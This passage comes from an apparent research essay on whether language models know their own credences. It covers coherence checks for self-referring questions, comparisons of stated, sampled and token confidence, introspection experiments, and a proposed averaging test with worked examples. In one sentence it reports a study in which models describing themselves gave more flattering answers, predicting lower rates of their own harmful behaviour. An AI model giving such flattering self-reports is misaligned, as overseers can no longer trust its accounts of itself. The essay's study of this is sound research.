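These limits apply to probability assignments over all the sentences of arithmetic, but a questionnaire has finitely many questions. If the evaluator specifies the conditions under which each self-referring sentence is true, an ordinary coherence check can handle the questionnaire.

To detect self-reference, the evaluator can draw an arrow from each question to every question whose credence it mentions, then look for loops. Ordinary nesting never produces a loop. A loop may pass through several questions, as when A is "my credence in B is at least one half" and B is "my credence in A is below one half". Under exact self-knowledge, no pair of credences in A and B is coherent, although neither sentence mentions itself. The wording of a question doesn't always reveal a loop. In Smith's case, the evaluator would need to know who will be prime minister.

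Whether a loop causes a paradox can depend on the system's other answers. One example is the sentence "it will rain, or my credence in this sentence is below one half". A system whose credence in rain is 0.7 can coherently answer 0.7, but if its credence in rain is 0.2, no answer is coherent. The evaluator should therefore check the ordinary reports first, then add the conditions under which the self-referring sentences are true, but not the system's credences in them. If adding these conditions makes a coherent list incoherent, no answer could have passed, and the evaluator should exclude the question. The evaluator should also leave it out of accuracy scores when, as with G, every possible answer has a squared error of at least 0.25.

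The alternative is to keep the question and allow a tolerance, such as 0.005 for answers rounded to two decimals. For each statement that a credence is below some threshold, the certificate then records one of three cases:

- If the credence is below the threshold by more than the tolerance, the statement has probability 1.
- If it is above the threshold by more than the tolerance, the statement has probability 0.
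- If it is within the tolerance, the checker treats the statement as a new basic claim, which may have any probability.

The conditions remain linear, so the check stays in NP. For G, an answer of 0.5 passes and 0.8 fails. An answer of 0.5 also passes in the rain example with a credence of 0.2 in rain.

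## Do language models know their own credences?

Under the certainty principle, "I am 70% sure that my credence in A is 0.8" is incoherent, but the principle is only reasonable for a system that can find out what its credences are. If a system can't, the 70% may be a sensible estimate, and applying the principle would count the system's ignorance as incoherence.

### Three possible meanings of "my credence"

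Nobody can look up a language model's credence, so an evaluator has to compare a nested report with something measurable. The three ways of measuring confidence that Keeling and Street distinguish give three candidates:

- the probability the model states when asked directly about A
- the spread of its answers over many new sessions
- the probability it gives to particular answer tokens, which are the words or pieces of words it outputs one at a time

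Suppose a model states a probability of 0.9 for claim A. In ten new sessions, it states 0.9 seven times and 0.7 three times. When asked whether A is true, it gives the token "True" a probability of 0.6. The 70% in the report "I am 70% sure that my credence in A is 0.9" exactly matches how often the model stated 0.9 in the new sessions. But that 70% is too low if the model's credence is the 0.9 it first stated, and the report assigns 70% to a false claim if its credence is the token probability.

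*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes how to read the token probability. The model proposes an answer and then judges whether it is correct. The method adds up the probabilities of all the ways to write "True", with or without a capital or a leading space, and does the same for "False". It then divides the "True" total by the sum of the two totals. If the totals are 0.45 and 0.30, with the rest on other words, the token probability is 0.45/0.75 = 0.6.

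A similar method works for numerical answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow "0." and represents each digit by the middle of its range, so 7 counts as 0.75. If 7 has a probability of 0.6, 8 has 0.3 and 5 has 0.1, the expected answer is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.76. A single reading gives the whole distribution of answers, but only for answers that follow the same text. A model that reasons before it answers writes different text each time, and the digit probabilities change with it.

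Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's stated probability depends on the reasoning it writes first, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason about a case several times without committing to a number, then collected several probabilities from each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half the variance in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So when a model is asked what probability it would give, the correct answer depends partly on reasoning it has not written yet.

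### How far the measurements disagree

Some differences between a model's stated probability and how often it gives an answer are harmless. A model trained to be right as often as possible should always predict heads for a coin that it believes lands heads 70% of the time, but it should state 0.7 when asked for the probability. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that researchers often confuse distributions over words, responses and events in the world, and that asking for a probability is a different task from asking for a prediction.

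Other disagreements are errors. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes a model that may give answer A with 100% confidence in one session and answer B with 95% in the next. In tests of five models, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above average token confidence on the same questions. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

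Studies differ on which measurement best predicts whether an answer is correct. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared such measurements in 30 experimental conditions with open-weight models. Agreement among repeated answers separated right from wrong answers about twice as well as stated confidence did, but took about ten times as much computation. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that stated confidence worked better for two model families. When they compared a correct answer with a wrong one, stated confidence was higher for the correct answer about 95% of the time, and agreement was higher 77% to 79% of the time.

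Meyer and colleagues tested only 100 questions and used only three extra answers per question, so agreement could take just four values. They also found that all three extra answers supported the model's answer in six of its 17 errors. More samples would not fix this, because a model with a firm misconception repeats it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the ranking of the methods can also change with how they are compared, even when the answers are the same.

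How well a stated probability predicts correctness is a poor test of whether it reports the model's credence, since credences can be badly wrong. It is more useful to know what produces the stated number. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) concludes that stated confidence partly reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer. In two Gemma models, classifiers using the internal activations just after an answer predicted with high accuracy whether the model would later decline to commit to it. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence and token confidence influence behaviour independently. If that is right, "my credence in A" may not refer to any single number inside the model.

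### Can models predict their own answers?

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues studied an easier question in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had each model judge whether a proposed answer was correct and predict whether it knew the answer to a question. A model can do well at this by recognising hard questions, so success does not show that it knows its own credences.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second character of their output for a given prompt. Training GPT-4o on its own behaviour raised its accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained models on each other's behaviour, to test whether a model can predict itself better than an observer can. After training on the same data about Llama 70B's behaviour, Llama 70B predicted that behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than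 GPT-4o did.

This advantage might exist because a model predicts similar models well and is most similar to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for similarity by including versions of the same model that differed only in their random starting values. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was more grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. The correlations never exceeded 0.25, and a model's answers matched its own sentence probabilities no better than those of its near-identical versions. However, the probability of producing a sentence is not a credence that the sentence is grammatical, so the experiment shows that the models lack access to their token probabilities, but is weaker evidence about whether they know their credences in ordinary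 claims.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a nested report. They gave models ethical dilemmas with two options, A and B, and recorded how often each model chose A in ten runs with reasoning. In another ten runs, the model had to predict, without reasoning, which option it would choose after reasoning. As a baseline, they also had it make the choice itself without reasoning.

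They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same. For example, if a model chooses A in 70% of the runs where it reasons first, a forecast of 60% has a divergence of 0.02, and choosing A 90% of the time without reasoning has a divergence of 0.15. GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were. Across all tasks, models also predicted their own choices better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This is the best evidence that a current model can anticipate where its reasoning will lead. But the models predicted choices, not credences, and the comparison did not control for similarity between models, as the grammar study did.

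Models do worse when they have to describe the spread of their answers in words. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to summarize all the answers they might give to a factual question. To score each summary, they had a second model fill in missing words in new answers, once guided by the summary and once by 50 actual answers. A summary scored higher when the two sets of guesses were closer.

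Asking a model to summarise its possible answers did not reliably give a lower error than taking its single most likely answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, the error was 0.094 for the single answer, 0.104 for a summary written after reasoning about the possibilities, and 0.089 for a summary of ten of its own sampled answers. Qwen2.5 72B's reasoned summaries often listed alternatives that did not appear in its sampled answers. On 36% of questions, the summary was uncertain although the sampled answers all agreed. These models could describe their uncertainty when shown a sample of their answers, but could not do so reliably from the question alone.

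The largest negative result is from *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which tested 12 model configurations, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine evaluations of behaviour. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, for each of many school and university subjects. The model had to predict these rates, and its score was the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

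| What the predictor answers | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Average of what other models predict about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

A model's predictions about itself matched its own behaviour only slightly better than they matched other models' behaviour (0.27 versus 0.25). Asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general mainly made the answers more flattering, lowering predicted rates of harmful behaviour by 0.15. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training.

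Blandfort and Pawar suggest that their results are worse than those of Binder and colleagues because no single pass through the network computes a rate over many situations. In their explanation, training can connect a report to the model's response to a single prompt because the model computes that response in one pass. A nested report falls between these cases. It concerns only one claim, but if the model reasons before answering, its stated probability depends on text it has not yet written.

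### What counts as introspection

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access "mixed", and part of the disagreement is about definitions. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan proposed that a model introspects whenever it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the description. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this definition is too easy to satisfy. Someone can correctly report having a fever after reading a thermometer, but so could anyone else who read it. They require the report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation.

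Their experiment bears directly on nested reports because it concerns temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's outputs are. Each of four models wrote a sentence and then judged whether its own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when they had been asked to write a crazy sentence and "low" when they had been asked for a factual one. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

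The spread of a model's answers depends on its sampling temperature, so the model can't work out the spread without that information. Suppose that each answer is a single token, and that at temperature 1 the model has a 60% chance of answering 0.8 and a 40% chance of answering 0.6. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so the chance of answering 0.8 rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. At temperature 0, the model always answers 0.8. An evaluator who asks a model to forecast its own answers should therefore state the temperature.

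*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the best-known positive claim, that current models have a limited, functional form of introspective awareness. In its main experiment, researchers added a pattern representing a concept to a Claude model's activations, and the model sometimes detected it. When the pattern represented text in capital letters, for example, the model might report an "overly intense" concept.

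Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such a model may notice only that something is unusual. They added trials where the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four open-weight models frequently reported an injection in these trials too, though they could not test the Claude model itself. They also argue that introspection requires a model to represent its own states as states, which accuracy alone can't establish. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a measurement exceeds a threshold could be accurate without any self-monitoring.

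*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tests whether models can use knowledge of their own states to make better choices, instead of relying on self-reports. It finds increasingly strong evidence that models released since early 2024 can, to a limited degree, use their own confidence and anticipate their own answers.

Whether a nested report is right matters more for a coherence check than how the model arrived at it. A model that correctly inferred its credences from general knowledge of AI systems would satisfy the strict principle just as well as one that introspected. But the principle requires a model to be certain of its credences, and no study here comes close to showing that models could be both certain and right about them. Evaluators therefore have little reason to apply it to current models. Averaging is a fairer standard because it allows a model to be unsure of its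 credences.

### A test of averaging

No published study seems to have asked a language model for a distribution over its own credences and compared the mean with its direct answer. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) is one of the studies that come close. It uses a prompt that asks for a probability and then for the model's confidence in that probability. But an answer of 0.7 with confidence 0.9 doesn't include the other values the model considers possible, so the mean can't be calculated.

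*Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether a model's starting credence predicts how that credence will change during reasoning. If a model's credence ends at 0.8 on average across the questions where it started at 0.7, the model could have moved to 0.8 at once. This tests averaging over time, but it uses measurements of the later credences, so the model doesn't have to forecast them.

A direct test could work as follows:

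1. Write three wordings of a question about the probability of A. Ask each one in several new sessions and average the answers.
2. In other sessions, quote one wording and ask the model how likely it is to give each possible answer if it receives that question in a new session.
3. Subtract the average direct answer from the mean of the forecast.

Here are invented results for one claim, where the model expects to answer 0.6, 0.8 or 0.9:

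| Wording | Average direct answer | Forecast for 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 | Mean of the forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 10%, 50%, 40% | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 20%, 50%, 30% | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.84 | 0.13 |

The average gap is 0.10, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.21, so three wordings of one claim are not enough to rule out an average gap of zero. A gap of 0.05 for a single wording would also mean little, since Meyer and colleagues found that equivalent prompts changed stated confidence by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, even for the same answer.

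With more claims, we can separate noise from lasting conflict using the method Potash applied to the law of total probability. Suppose a second claim has gaps of 0.09, −0.07 and −0.02, which average zero. The variance between wordings is 0.0019 for the first claim and 0.0067 for the second, so the mean variance is 0.0043. The squared average gaps are 0.01 and 0, so their mean is 0.005. Each average gap comes from three wordings, so we subtract a third of the mean variance, which leaves about 0.0036. The square root of that, 0.06, estimates the typical lasting gap. Potash's intervals were still wide with 57 items, so a real test should use a few hundred claims.

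A gap between the mean of the model's forecast and its average direct answer is evidence against averaging only if the model's answers express its credences, because a model can coherently expect its next answer to misstate its credence. The test also cannot distinguish incoherence from poor self-knowledge. An accurate forecast of the model's own answers would have the average direct answer as its mean, so a model that predicts its answers badly can produce the same gap.

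Using reasoning for only some of the answers solves the second problem. The evaluator asks for P(A) without reasoning, asks for a forecast of the answer the model would give after reasoning, and then lets it reason and answer in new sessions. The three averages can differ in informative ways:

| Direct answer, no reasoning | Mean forecast of the reasoned answer | Actual mean after reasoning | Interpretation |
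|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | satisfies averaging, forecast correct |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 | satisfies averaging, forecast wrong |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | violates averaging, forecast correct |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 | violates averaging, forecast wrong |

A model that expects its credence after reasoning to be 0.85 on average should answer 0.85 now, unless it expects the reasoning to mislead it. The evaluator can check for this exception by asking whether the model would trust its reasoned answer over its immediate one. This version of the test doesn't use the strict principle, because the model is forecasting a later credence.

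With 200 claims, three wordings and ten sessions for each of the three questions, the test would take 18,000 answers, about a twentieth of the number Andrews and Sarkar collected.
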